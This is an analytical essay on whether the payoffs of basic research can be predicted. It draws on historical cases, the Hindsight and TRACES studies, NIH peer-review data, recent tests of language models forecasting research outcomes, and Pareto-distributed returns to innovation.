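Number theory, the study of whole numbers, had the reputation of being the least useful part of mathematics. G. H. Hardy, a leading practitioner, wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had found a warlike use for it and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT used it to build a code, now called RSA, that lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. It works like this:

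1. The receiver picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, *n* = 33, along with another number, *e* = 3.
2. The receiver works out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and finds a secret number *d* such that *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20. Here *d* = 7.
3. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64 and transmits the remainder on division by 33, which is 31.
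4. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7 and takes the remainder on division by 33. The answer is 4.

The last step always recovers the message because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. An eavesdropper who could factor *n* into its two primes could also find *d*, but no publicly known method can factor *n* in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

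The RSA code, developed at MIT in 1977 with support from the US National Science Foundation and the Navy, uses a theorem that Euler published in 1763. Euler had been living on a salary from the Prussian king's academy, and neither he nor the king could have foreseen this use, which depends on computers. But the use came 214 years later, and a funder in 1763 who discounted future benefits at 3% a year would have valued a million pounds in 1977 at about £1,800. The code also relied mainly on old mathematics, so it is weaker evidence than people think for paying number theorists today. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same method in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. It seems that somebody was going to look for such a code once computer networks needed one.

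Neural networks are computer programs, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learn from examples. People predicted their uses decades before they were practical. Frank Rosenblatt built one in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy, and newspapers reported that such machines would soon see, talk and translate. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not learn certain elementary patterns. The British research council then asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess artificial intelligence. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and British funding shrank. Lighthill mainly criticised robots and general problem-solving programs. He was kinder to research that used computers to study the brain, so the report was not a specific misjudgment of neural networks, as people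 sometimes say it was.

A few researchers kept working on neural networks. In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist, described a network that stores memories in the way that certain magnetic materials settle into stable patterns. Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, helped develop methods for training networks with several layers, and from 1987 worked in Canada with support from a mostly government-funded institute. These methods began to clearly outperform their rivals around 2012, when researchers had millions of labelled photographs from the internet and fast chips designed for video games. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. A forecaster in 1973 could have named the uses of neural networks fairly accurately. It was harder to predict whether and when the networks would work, since both depended on inventions outside the field.

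Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine for "light-gated ion channels and optogenetics" (Nobel Assembly, *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026*, 2026). Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026) traces the work to the question of how a single-celled green alga with no brain can swim towards light. Hegemann suspected that the cell's light sensor was also a channel through which charged particles could flow. He and Nagel identified proteins, called channelrhodopsins, that open in blue light and let charged particles into the cell. Nerve cells also signal through flows of charge. Deisseroth's group at Stanford put the gene for one of the proteins into nerve cells from rats, and showed in 2005 that flashes of blue light could trigger signals with millisecond precision. Two years later the method worked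 in living mice. Researchers can use it to switch on chosen brain cells and see what the animal does. Wiley Industry News' *Horwitz Prize for foundational work on optogenetics* reports that scientists have also used it to help a blind patient see again.

Hegemann and Nagel are both former Max Planck researchers, according to the Max Planck Society's *Congratulations to Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel on the 2026 Nobel Prize* (2026). When they identified the proteins, Nagel was at one of the society's institutes and Hegemann was a professor at the University of Regensburg. German federal and state governments provide most of the money for both institutions. A grant committee reading a proposal on how algae swim could not have guessed that the research would help to explain memory. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote in 1979 that brain researchers needed a way to control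 one type of cell while leaving the others alone, and he later suggested light as the ideal signal. Neuroscientists knew they needed such a tool but had no reason to look for it in algae.

### What success stories leave out

All these cases, like Flexner's, start from something valuable and work backwards, so they leave out the failures. That omission can even reverse a comparison between kinds of research. Suppose that 70 out of 100 great inventions go back to research done from curiosity and 30 to research with a practical aim. If scientists carried out 10,000 projects of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, the success rates are 0.7% and 3%. The practical projects succeeded more than four times as often, even though they produced fewer of the inventions. A history of the 100 inventions would not show this, because it would leave out the other 10,900 projects.

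Before 1950 the physicists Andrei Sakharov and Frederick Frank predicted that a muon, a short-lived particle like a heavy electron, could pull two hydrogen nuclei close enough to fuse and release energy. Luis Alvarez's group came across the effect at Berkeley in 1956. Roe and Llewellyn Smith (1997), in *What's the Use of Basic Science?*, both describe it as a near miss, since muons might have powered the world if they lived somewhat longer. They decay after about two millionths of a second, so the process is not a practical source of energy. Research with practical aims can fail too. From 1982 Japan's government spent roughly $400 million over ten years on its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers based on formal logic, but the rest of the industry took a different approach.

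Even a complete list of successes and failures would not show what would have happened otherwise. People ask two different questions about this, and the historical cases support a different answer to each.

J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, argued in a 1916 speech that searching for a use would not have led to the discovery that made it possible. Surgeons were then using X-rays to find bullets in wounded soldiers. Thomson said that applied research on locating bullets might have produced better probes, but nobody could imagine it producing X-rays, which came from an investigation into the nature of electricity. Hendrik Casimir, a physicist who ran research at the electronics company Philips, made the same point about transistors, nuclear power and radio. He allowed that people who wanted these things might conceivably have stumbled on the science, but said it did not happen that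 way. The argument is persuasive for X-rays and algae, but a little less so for the transistor, because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a solid-state amplifier in 1925, before anyone had a quantum theory of solids. There is no good evidence that he ever got one to work, and without the theory it would have been hard to find out why one failed.

If one scientist had not made a discovery, another would often have made it soon afterward. Schrödinger and Heisenberg formulated quantum mechanics within a year of each other. Two German physicists in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, built a transistor in 1948 without knowing of the one at Bell Labs. Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow had the idea of the maser at about the same time as Charles Townes. Gero Miesenböck was controlling nerve cells with light in 2002, using proteins from the eyes of fruit flies. In such cases,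 a funder who pays for the work brings the discovery forward by some months or years, and the benefit is only the value of having it earlier.

Bringing a development forward can still be worth a great deal. Llewellyn Smith, then head of CERN, had earlier tried with the economist John Kay to value the science behind electricity. They assumed that Britain's national income would be at least 5% lower without electricity, and estimated that developing it one year sooner was worth at least £20 billion in 1985. The 5% is a guess, but they were right to value the earlier development of electricity, and Lederman and Carrigan should have measured the same kind of gain.

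Llewellyn Smith applied the same standard to his own laboratory, CERN. Physicists often cite the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee devised there to help scattered researchers share information. Llewellyn Smith wrote that it would be very surprising if so much money produced no useful by-products, and that similar sums spent on other advanced technology would have produced some too. A fair account would have to compare the by-products of both kinds of spending.

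### Why two governments' counts disagreed

In the 1960s two US government agencies tried to use counts instead of anecdotes. The Department of Defense's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of specialists, each given about three months, compared most of these with an earlier system that did roughly the same job, listed the science and technology that the earlier one lacked, and traced each item back to the work that produced it. They identified 710 such pieces of work, which they called events.

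The results pleased people who wanted research to have a practical purpose. Work that the Defense Department had supported directly or indirectly produced 95% of the useful events, although other funders had paid for about $6 billion of the roughly $16 billion spent on relevant research, or nearly 40%. A particular weapon was the objective of 61% of the events. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and only 9% were science. Research with no practical aim accounted for 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events.

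The National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund research without a mission, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (*TRACES*, 1968). *TRACES* followed five innovations back to their origins and concluded that such research had provided the starting point in every case. About 70% of the events it traced were research of this kind.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
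|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 20 military systems, most of them improvements on earlier ones | The contraceptive pill, video recorder, electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation |
| **What counted** | Only what the earlier system lacked | The whole history up to the first working version |
| **How far back** | To 1945, about 20 years | To the 1850s |
| **Share of events with no practical aim** | 0.3% | About 70% |

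(Ferrites are ceramics that early computers used for memory, and matrix isolation is a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas.)

Critics of Hindsight mostly blamed its short look-back period, and the dates in TRACES allow a rough test of how much that mattered. In TRACES, 70% of the events without a mission had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with only 38% of those with one. Of every 100 events, 70 had no mission, 20 had one, and 10 were development work. If all the development work fell in the last 20 years, a 20-year limit would leave 21 events without a mission, about 12 with one, and all 10 of development. The share without a mission would then fall from 70% to a little under half. The look-back period therefore made a large difference, but it cannot by itself explain Hindsight's figure of 0.3%.

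Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. When an engineer compares a new missile with an older one, everything the two have in common drops out of the count. Minuteman II inherited transistors from Minuteman I, so the transistor isn't counted, and neither are Newton's laws. A video recorder has no such predecessor, so all the earlier work behind it is counted. The classification rules also mattered. Each TRACES team decided for itself which research had no mission, and in Hindsight an event as important as the invention of the transistor counted the same as a minor one.

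Each agency found that its own kind of research was the productive kind, which should make a reader wary of both findings. But the two are compatible. A defence ministry planning its next missile will rely mostly on recent work with a clear aim, while a new kind of product rests on science that may be decades older. The Defense Department said something similar in its final report, where it denied having examined the role of basic science and thought it "hardly likely" that people ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor.

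The investigators also examined a sample of the important scientific contributions that had come from outside the recognised experts. They found that the scientists concerned had typically disagreed with their peers about which approach to take, moved away, and found new money. The investigators therefore recommended keeping several sources of funds for every field. But neither they nor the TRACES teams had started from a list of research projects and counted how many led to anything.

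### Counting papers, patents and grants

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, applied a similar method to medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances, such as open-heart surgery, in treating heart and lung disease over the previous 30 years. With the help of about 140 consultants, they picked out 529 key articles that had made these advances possible. In 41% of the articles, the scientists had shown no interest in a clinical problem.

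The study considerably influenced American health budgets, but its result depends on which articles the consultants thought essential, and another panel might have chosen differently. Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason, in *Basic Research and Health* (2003), judged the method unreliable and impossible to repeat. When they traced citations back from advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, basic research made up between 2% and 21% of the articles, depending on how they counted. This doesn't refute the original figure of 41%, because newborn care is a different field from heart surgery, but it suggests that nobody should apply that figure to medicine in general.

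Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million scientific articles through their citations in *The Dual Frontier* (2017). They counted an article as one step from practical use if a patent cited it, two steps if no patent cited it but a one-step article did, and so on. They found that 80% of articles with at least one citation had a chain leading forward to a patent, and 61% of patents had a chain leading back to an article. The typical distance was two to four steps. Mathematics articles were the farthest from patents, at about five steps.

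The 80% figure is impressive because Ahmadpoor and Jones did not pick out successes. But they left out articles that nobody cites, and a long chain of citations is weak evidence that a patent depended on the article at the other end. If a patent cites one article and every article cites 25 others, the patent is within four steps of more than 16,000 articles, ignoring overlaps, and its inventor would have managed without most of them.

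Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat came closest to what a funder needs in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), because they tracked all 365,380 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2007, including those that led nowhere. They looked for patents that came directly from each grant and for patents by anyone that cited an article the grant had supported. Just under 10% of grants produced a patent directly, while about 30% produced an article that a patent later cited. For patents on drugs that reached the market, the figures were below 1% and about 5%.

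About 70% of the grants had no link to any patent by the time of the study, although a few of the later ones may still gain one, and an unpatented treatment can still save lives. A patent citation is also weak evidence of practical value, since most patents are worth little. But most of the practical influence was indirect, through articles that other people read and used, as one would expect if researchers rarely know who will benefit from their work.

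Li, Azoulay and Sampat also compared grants for basic research with grants aimed at particular diseases, and found no systematic difference in how likely patents were to cite them. A health agency funded nearly all of this research, even the most basic, so we can infer little from the result about astronomy or number theory. Within medicine, it is evidence against the view that a practical aim makes research useless for unforeseen purposes, and equally against cutting basic grants on the ground that they never lead to anything.

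## How well reviewers and language models predict results

Researchers can estimate how poor forecasts of research usually are by comparing predictions about many projects with what happened. Historical cases can't show this, because people remember the forecasts that failed. Most of these predictions come from *peer review*, in which other researchers in the field score proposals for a funding agency. A few recent ones come from language models, the AI systems that read and write text.

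### Review scores and citations

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends each grant application to a committee of scientists who know the topic. For most of the period from 1980 to 2008, up to three members read each application closely and proposed scores. The committee dropped the weakest 40 to 50% of applications, then discussed and voted on the rest. The NIH converted the average vote into a percentile from 0 (best) to 100 (worst) and normally funded applications in that order until the money ran out.

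Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested these scores on 137,215 funded NIH grants in *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015). For each grant, they counted the articles that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those articles by 2013, and any related patents. Citations varied widely. Half of the grants drew 116 or fewer, but the mean was 291 and the standard deviation was 574.

A good score might only reflect a famous applicant. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier articles and citations, experience, previous grants, institution, gender and ethnicity. Their estimate has the form

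expected citations = *C* × e^(−0.0158*s*)

where *s* is the percentile score and *C* stands for everything else. One standard deviation of the score was 10.17 points, and e^(−0.0158 × 10.17) is about 0.85. A score worse by that much therefore went with about 15% fewer citations. Before any adjustment the gap was about 19%, so most of what the reviewers had noticed was not in the applicant's CV.

The same difference in score was associated with 7% fewer articles, 14% fewer patents, and 22% fewer articles among the most cited 0.1% of their year. The last figure is evidence against the complaint that committees turn away potentially important work. But the scores did not help screen out grants whose articles hardly anyone would cite.

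A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

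They also divided the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half and reported a measure called the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that a grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half, with ties counting as half. Perfect scores would give 1 and random ones 0.5. The NIH's scores gave 0.54, so a committee using them to choose between two such grants would be right about 54 times in 100.

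### Why both findings are right

People have cited the first paper to vindicate peer review and the second to condemn it, but the two sets of numbers fit together. Fang and colleagues found that each extra point of score went with 9.6 fewer citations. The scores in their sample had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so a score worse by that much went with 9.6 × 5.6, or about 54, fewer citations. That is 19% of the mean of 291 in the full sample, which is a considerable loss. But individual grants varied far more than this, with a standard deviation of 574. The share of variation that the score explains is roughly the square of the ratio:

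(54 / 574)² ≈ 0.009

This is just under 1%, close to the published figure. An agency that awards thousands of grants will get noticeably more citations if it follows the scores. But if it has to choose between an applicant with a score of 8 and one with a score of 12, it should expect a difference of about 38 citations, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck.

The range of scores also matters, because it is easier to tell a good application from a mediocre one than to rank the good ones, and Li and Agha included about 34,000 grants with scores worse than 20. Among the top 20%, grants with scores of 2 or better drew significantly more citations than the rest, but scores between 3 and 20 did little to predict citations, so Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH might choose among its best applications by lottery.

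Both papers cover only applications that were funded, and by 2013 the NIH was funding just 14% of the applications it received. A test can look useless among people who have already passed it. A university that admits only students with top exam marks may find that the marks barely predict who does best there, but that would not justify admitting students at random. Following up the rejected applicants would not entirely solve the problem, because the successful applicants' grants pay for staff and equipment that help them produce articles.

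Li and Agha found that the committees had apparently misjudged one group, the approximately 1% of funded grants with scores worse than 50. These were usually funded because an official had made an exception, and they did better than their scores implied. The group is small and unusual, but its results suggest that someone in the agency had information the committee lacked.

### What citations leave out

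A citation shows only that another researcher mentioned an article, not that the work had the value to society that a funder cares about. The most cited scientific paper, published by Oliver Lowry and three colleagues in 1951, describes a way to measure protein and has more than 300,000 citations. It was extremely useful to laboratories, but few people would rank it above the founding papers of quantum mechanics, which have far fewer citations. Li and Agha said they would have preferred to link grants to health and survival, but that such measures were difficult to construct.

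Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004. Grants became harder to win over the same years, so later grants tended to have better scores. Some of the weak correlation they found may therefore come from these two trends rather than from reviewers' judgment. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

Early citations are a particularly poor guide to unusual work. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan identified articles that cited combinations of journals that no earlier article had. The most novel of these were less likely than other articles to be among the most cited after three years, but more likely after fifteen. A funder that judged its grants by citations after three years would tend to count some of its best ones as failures.

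These flaws don't all bias the results in the same direction. Reviewers might be better or worse at recognising socially valuable research than at predicting citations, and we can't tell which from the NIH studies.

### Disagreement among reviewers

If reviewers could tell which applications were best, they would tend to agree with one another. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues tested whether they do. The researchers gave 25 real applications for cancer research to 43 experienced reviewers, divided into four committees that followed the NIH's procedure. The NIH had funded 16 of the applications on first submission and the other nine after revision.

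Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer, on average, than two scores for different applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what was in it.

This result has the same limitation as the studies of citations, because the NIH eventually funded all 25 projects. Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee showed in *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (2021) that measured agreement between reviewers can fall to zero when researchers look only at the best proposals, even if reviewers agree moderately well over the full range. Reviewers have trouble ranking good applications, though they can probably recognise bad ones.

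More reviewers would help if they agreed at least a little. Suppose the correlation between any two reviewers' scores is *r*. The reliability of an average over *k* reviewers, meaning the share of its variation that comes from real differences between applications, is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between individual reviewers' scores (*r*) is 0.2, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.43, and it takes 16 reviewers to reach 0.8. If *r* is zero, adding reviewers does not make the average more reliable.

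Adding reviewers also does not correct a bias they share. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl looked for such a bias by running an experiment inside a medical school's real competition for diabetes research funding. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without seeing the applicants' names, for a total of 2,130 scores. The researchers measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of standard medical keywords that had never appeared together in earlier literature.

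Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the experts' lower scores can't be due to their choosing to review weaker proposals. But the experiment measured only scores, not later results, so the reviewers may have been right, and the novel projects may have been more likely to fail.

This is compatible with Li and Agha's finding that proposals with good scores produced more of the most cited articles. An article can be highly cited without being novel, so committees may favour influential work on average and still mark down the most novel proposals. Comparing scores with early citations would also tend to hide this mistake, since novel work gets lower scores and fewer early citations.

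### Predicting the results of experiments

Developers train language models on far more papers than any reviewer could read, so the models might predict results better than reviewers do. AI research is convenient for testing this because researchers can often run an experiment on a computer and score it within days.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two competing methods from conference papers had done better on a set of standard tests. The methods might be, for example, two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. It was right 77% of the time. Without the training it was right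 about 52% of the time, and o3, then one of the strongest models, did little better.

For 45 of the pairs, Wen and colleagues also asked specialists in language processing, with five judging each pair. The majority of the specialists chose correctly for 22 pairs (48.9%) and the model for 29 (64.4%). A difference of seven pairs could easily be luck, but the specialists did only about as well as chance, even though they were judging work in their own areas.

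They barely agreed with each other, either. On average, a specialist sided with the majority 75% of the time. This sounds respectable until one works out what chance would produce. When five people toss coins, the majority has three members with probability 20/32, four with probability 10/32, and five with probability 2/32. The average share of people in the majority is then

(3 × 20 + 4 × 10 + 5 × 2) / (5 × 32) = 69%

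Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which it could not have encountered before. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Even a modestly accurate forecast could be useful, because researchers had spent an average of 103 hours trying out each of these ideas.

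In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on a similar task. Like Wen and colleagues, they asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two methods, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, and one that picked a method at random and stuck with it would score 50%. The small model scored 77.1% after training, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

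The model was trained and tested on methods from the same years, so this was not quite a test of forecasting. On results from 2024 or later in other areas, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, its score fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could rank possible experiments by how much each would improve an AI system. The team assembled 2,653 experiments from nine research set-ups, each with a fixed starting system, budget and test. In each experiment, researchers changed something, such as the mixture of training data, and recorded the gain or loss. The experiments took about 172,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The team then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes whose results it had not seen.

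They scored the predictions mainly by rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the experiments with the real one:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of experiments and *d* is the difference between an experiment's predicted rank and its actual rank. If a model ranks five experiments 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their actual ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives 0 on average.

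Wang and colleagues tried this in five set-ups. The model averaged 0.51 when it had only a description of the experiments, and 0.77 when it could also read records of earlier experiments from the same set-up. Records from other set-ups also helped, but less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a partly different group of five. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one set-up, and the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them.

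The forecasts were good enough to save money. When the model had to choose three of 16 experiments, access to records from the same set-up reduced the loss from missing the best experiment by 58% on average.

Past results can also mislead a forecaster who picks the wrong ones for comparison, a problem Knight raised in general terms in his account of risk. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of one training adjustment would help a model in a new set-up, because the original adjustment had usually helped elsewhere. But the new set-up already used the original, and the variant made things worse. Claude, which had no records to work from, predicted the loss almost exactly.

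Most of these experiments are closer to what the OECD calls experimental development than to basic research. The researchers knew what they wanted to improve and how they would measure it, and in most of the set-ups they had already run more than a hundred similar experiments. A physicist asking a new kind of question has no record of similar experiments to give a model.

Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested predictions closer to basic research in *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (2025). They took summaries of published brain studies, altered the findings in a copy of each, and asked language models and neuroscientists which version was real. The models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Wen and colleagues consider this an easy task, since even a small model can do it after training. Recognising the right result when it is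 one of two on the page is certainly easier than predicting it from a description of the experiment, but the neuroscientists had the same advantage.

### Judging proposals and choosing questions

Reviewers have to decide whether a question is worth asking, as well as forecast the result. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could judge proposals for research on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from doing harm. They had a model write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt confident.

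Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing might produce. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

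The human figure somewhat overstates how well the researchers did. Before they talked to each other, they agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion among those who felt confident, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also leaving out close calls. More importantly, the test treats the experts' preference as the right answer, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. A model that disagrees with the experts loses marks even if it is right. That possibility deserves to be taken seriously, because the specialists in language processing could not pick the better of two methods.

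In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest language models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also mention broader analyses of "experimental research taste", according to which AI's ability to direct its own research now exceeds a human expert baseline.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six language models generated from the research literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models often identified the directions that a field would take but rarely the specific approaches. This comparison measures resemblance to what people did, however, and a model could propose a better approach that nobody tried. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the proposals came from gave the lowest marks to ideas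 with no counterpart in the human papers. Perhaps those ideas were worse, but the work of Boudreau and his colleagues suggests that reviewers would have given unfamiliar proposals low marks anyway.

A further difficulty in predicting what a field will do next is that vague predictions are easy to fulfil. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict five ideas that would appear in machine-learning papers over roughly the next three months, for 52 topics and 12 starting dates. GPT-4.1 got at least one idea right in 49% of cases when it worked from recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first summarised the literature. A much smaller model reached 95%, but its ideas were broader. A prediction counted as right if a paper matched it, whether or not that paper turned out to matter.

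### What the forecasts are about

Reviewers and language models have been tested on predicting such different things that it makes little sense to ask which are better forecasters in general.

| What the forecaster predicts | When the answer is known | How well forecasters do |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of a small change to an AI system | Within days or weeks | Average rank correlation of 0.77 for a language model with past records |
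| Which of two AI methods scores higher | Within weeks or months | 77% for specially trained models, much lower in unfamiliar fields |
| What a field will publish | Within about a year | Models often find the direction but rarely the approach |
| Citations to a medical grant's articles | Over many years | Scores explain about 1% of the variation among the best applications |
| Which proposal experts prefer | At once | 77% for other experts, 60% for the best model in August 2026 |

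The NIH evidence is the most relevant to basic research, because the agency funds much of it and the grants cover nearly three decades. But the evidence comes from one country's medical research and concerns influence on other scientists. The study of brain research is relevant to predicting whether a project will get a particular result. The AI experiments show that forecasts can be good where researchers have a clear target and many past results, but they give little reason to expect good forecasts in a field with neither.

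None of these tests covers the eventual use of results. Li and colleagues mention another benchmark, CUSP, in which models forecast scientific milestones, but reaching a milestone is different from finding a use for it. If a model had correctly predicted in 1917 that Einstein's stimulated emission was real, its prediction would have given no one a reason to expect fibre-optic telephone lines.

To directly test forecasts of how basic research will be used, somebody would have to record predictions about today's research and wait perhaps 40 years, as long as factories took to benefit from the dynamo. A quicker method might be to train a language model only on text from before, say, 1930 and ask it what people would do with quantum mechanics. But it would be hard to keep later knowledge out of the training text, and whoever chose the questions would already know which discoveries had turned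 out to be useful. To make the test fair, they would also have to ask about the many discoveries from the same years that led to nothing.

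## Rare large payoffs and how they are measured

The second premise of the argument for funding is that a few projects pay off enormously while most yield little or nothing. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if a few very large outcomes make up much of the total. The populations of American towns are distributed this way. New York had 8 million people in 2000 and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. Human height varies far less. The tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8, according to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*.

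The difference affects how well an average describes a group. If the tallest man on record joins 100 men who average 180 cm, their average height rises by less than a centimetre. But adding New York to a list of 100 towns with 50,000 people each raises the average population to about 129,000, which is not close to the population of any place on the list.

### The Pareto distribution

The simplest description of a heavy tail takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found the pattern in people's incomes. If *m* is the smallest possible payoff, the chance that a payoff *X* exceeds some larger amount *x* is

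P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

The number α is the *tail exponent*, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Suppose the smallest payoff is $1 million. If α is 1.5, about 3% of payoffs exceed $10 million and 0.1% exceed $100 million. If α is 1, the figures are 10% and 1%. (Newman's own exponent is larger by one, because he starts from a slightly different formula.)

When α is 2 or less, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is infinite. Anyone can still calculate a standard deviation from a sample, but it tends to keep growing as the sample grows. The insurer's method of predicting how far a total will stray from its average therefore no longer works.

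When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. For α above 1, the mean is α*m*/(α − 1), which is 3*m* when α is 1.5 and 11*m* when α is 1.1, and grows without limit as α approaches 1. The largest of *n* payoffs is typically around *m* × *n*^(1/α). If α is 0.7, a sample ten times as large therefore typically has a largest payoff about 27 times as large and an average nearly three times as large, so collecting more data raises the estimate of the mean without making it more accurate.

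No discovery is worth an infinite amount, so payoffs must have a ceiling. But if α is below 1 up to that ceiling, the true average depends mostly on how high the ceiling is, and nobody has observed payoffs of that size.

Newman also shows how to get from α to the share of the total that the largest payoffs hold. If α is above 1, the top fraction *q* of projects holds

share of the total = *q*^(1 − 1/α)

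With α at 1.5, for example, the top 10% hold 0.1^(1/3), or 46%.

### Eight sets of data on inventions

The best-known evidence comes from *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000), which examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total returns. A companion paper, *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000), describes the samples and estimates α for the upper tail of each. In most samples, this tail is roughly the most valuable quarter of cases. The table compares these estimates with the α given by the share formula.

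| Data set | What it records | Cases | Share of top 10% | α from the share | α fitted to the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions | Value of German patents filed in 1977 | 772 | 88% | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| American inventions | The same, for inventions from the US | 222 | 81–85% | 1.08–1.10 | 0.43 |
| Harvard | Patent royalties, 1977–95 | 118 | 84% | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| Six US universities | Patent royalties in each year, 1991–94 | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 1.03–1.04 | 0.61–0.65 |
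| Venture Economics | Gains and losses on start-ups, 1969–88 | 383 | 62% | 1.26 | 0.97 |
| Horsley Keogh | Gains and losses on start-ups, 1969–88 | 670 | 59% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Listed technology companies | Value in 1995 of shares first sold in 1983–86 | 110 | 62% | 1.26 | 0.82 |
| New drugs | Estimated profits in the US market: 1970s drugs | 98 | 55% | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| | The same, for drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.47 | 1.36 |

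The extremes of 48% and 93% correspond to α of about 1.47 and 1.03, but these values only illustrate how concentrated the returns are. The share formula assumes that α is above 1, so it cannot give a lower value, however heavy the tail. The fitted values of α are below 1 for everything except drugs, and an α below 1 would make the mean infinite.

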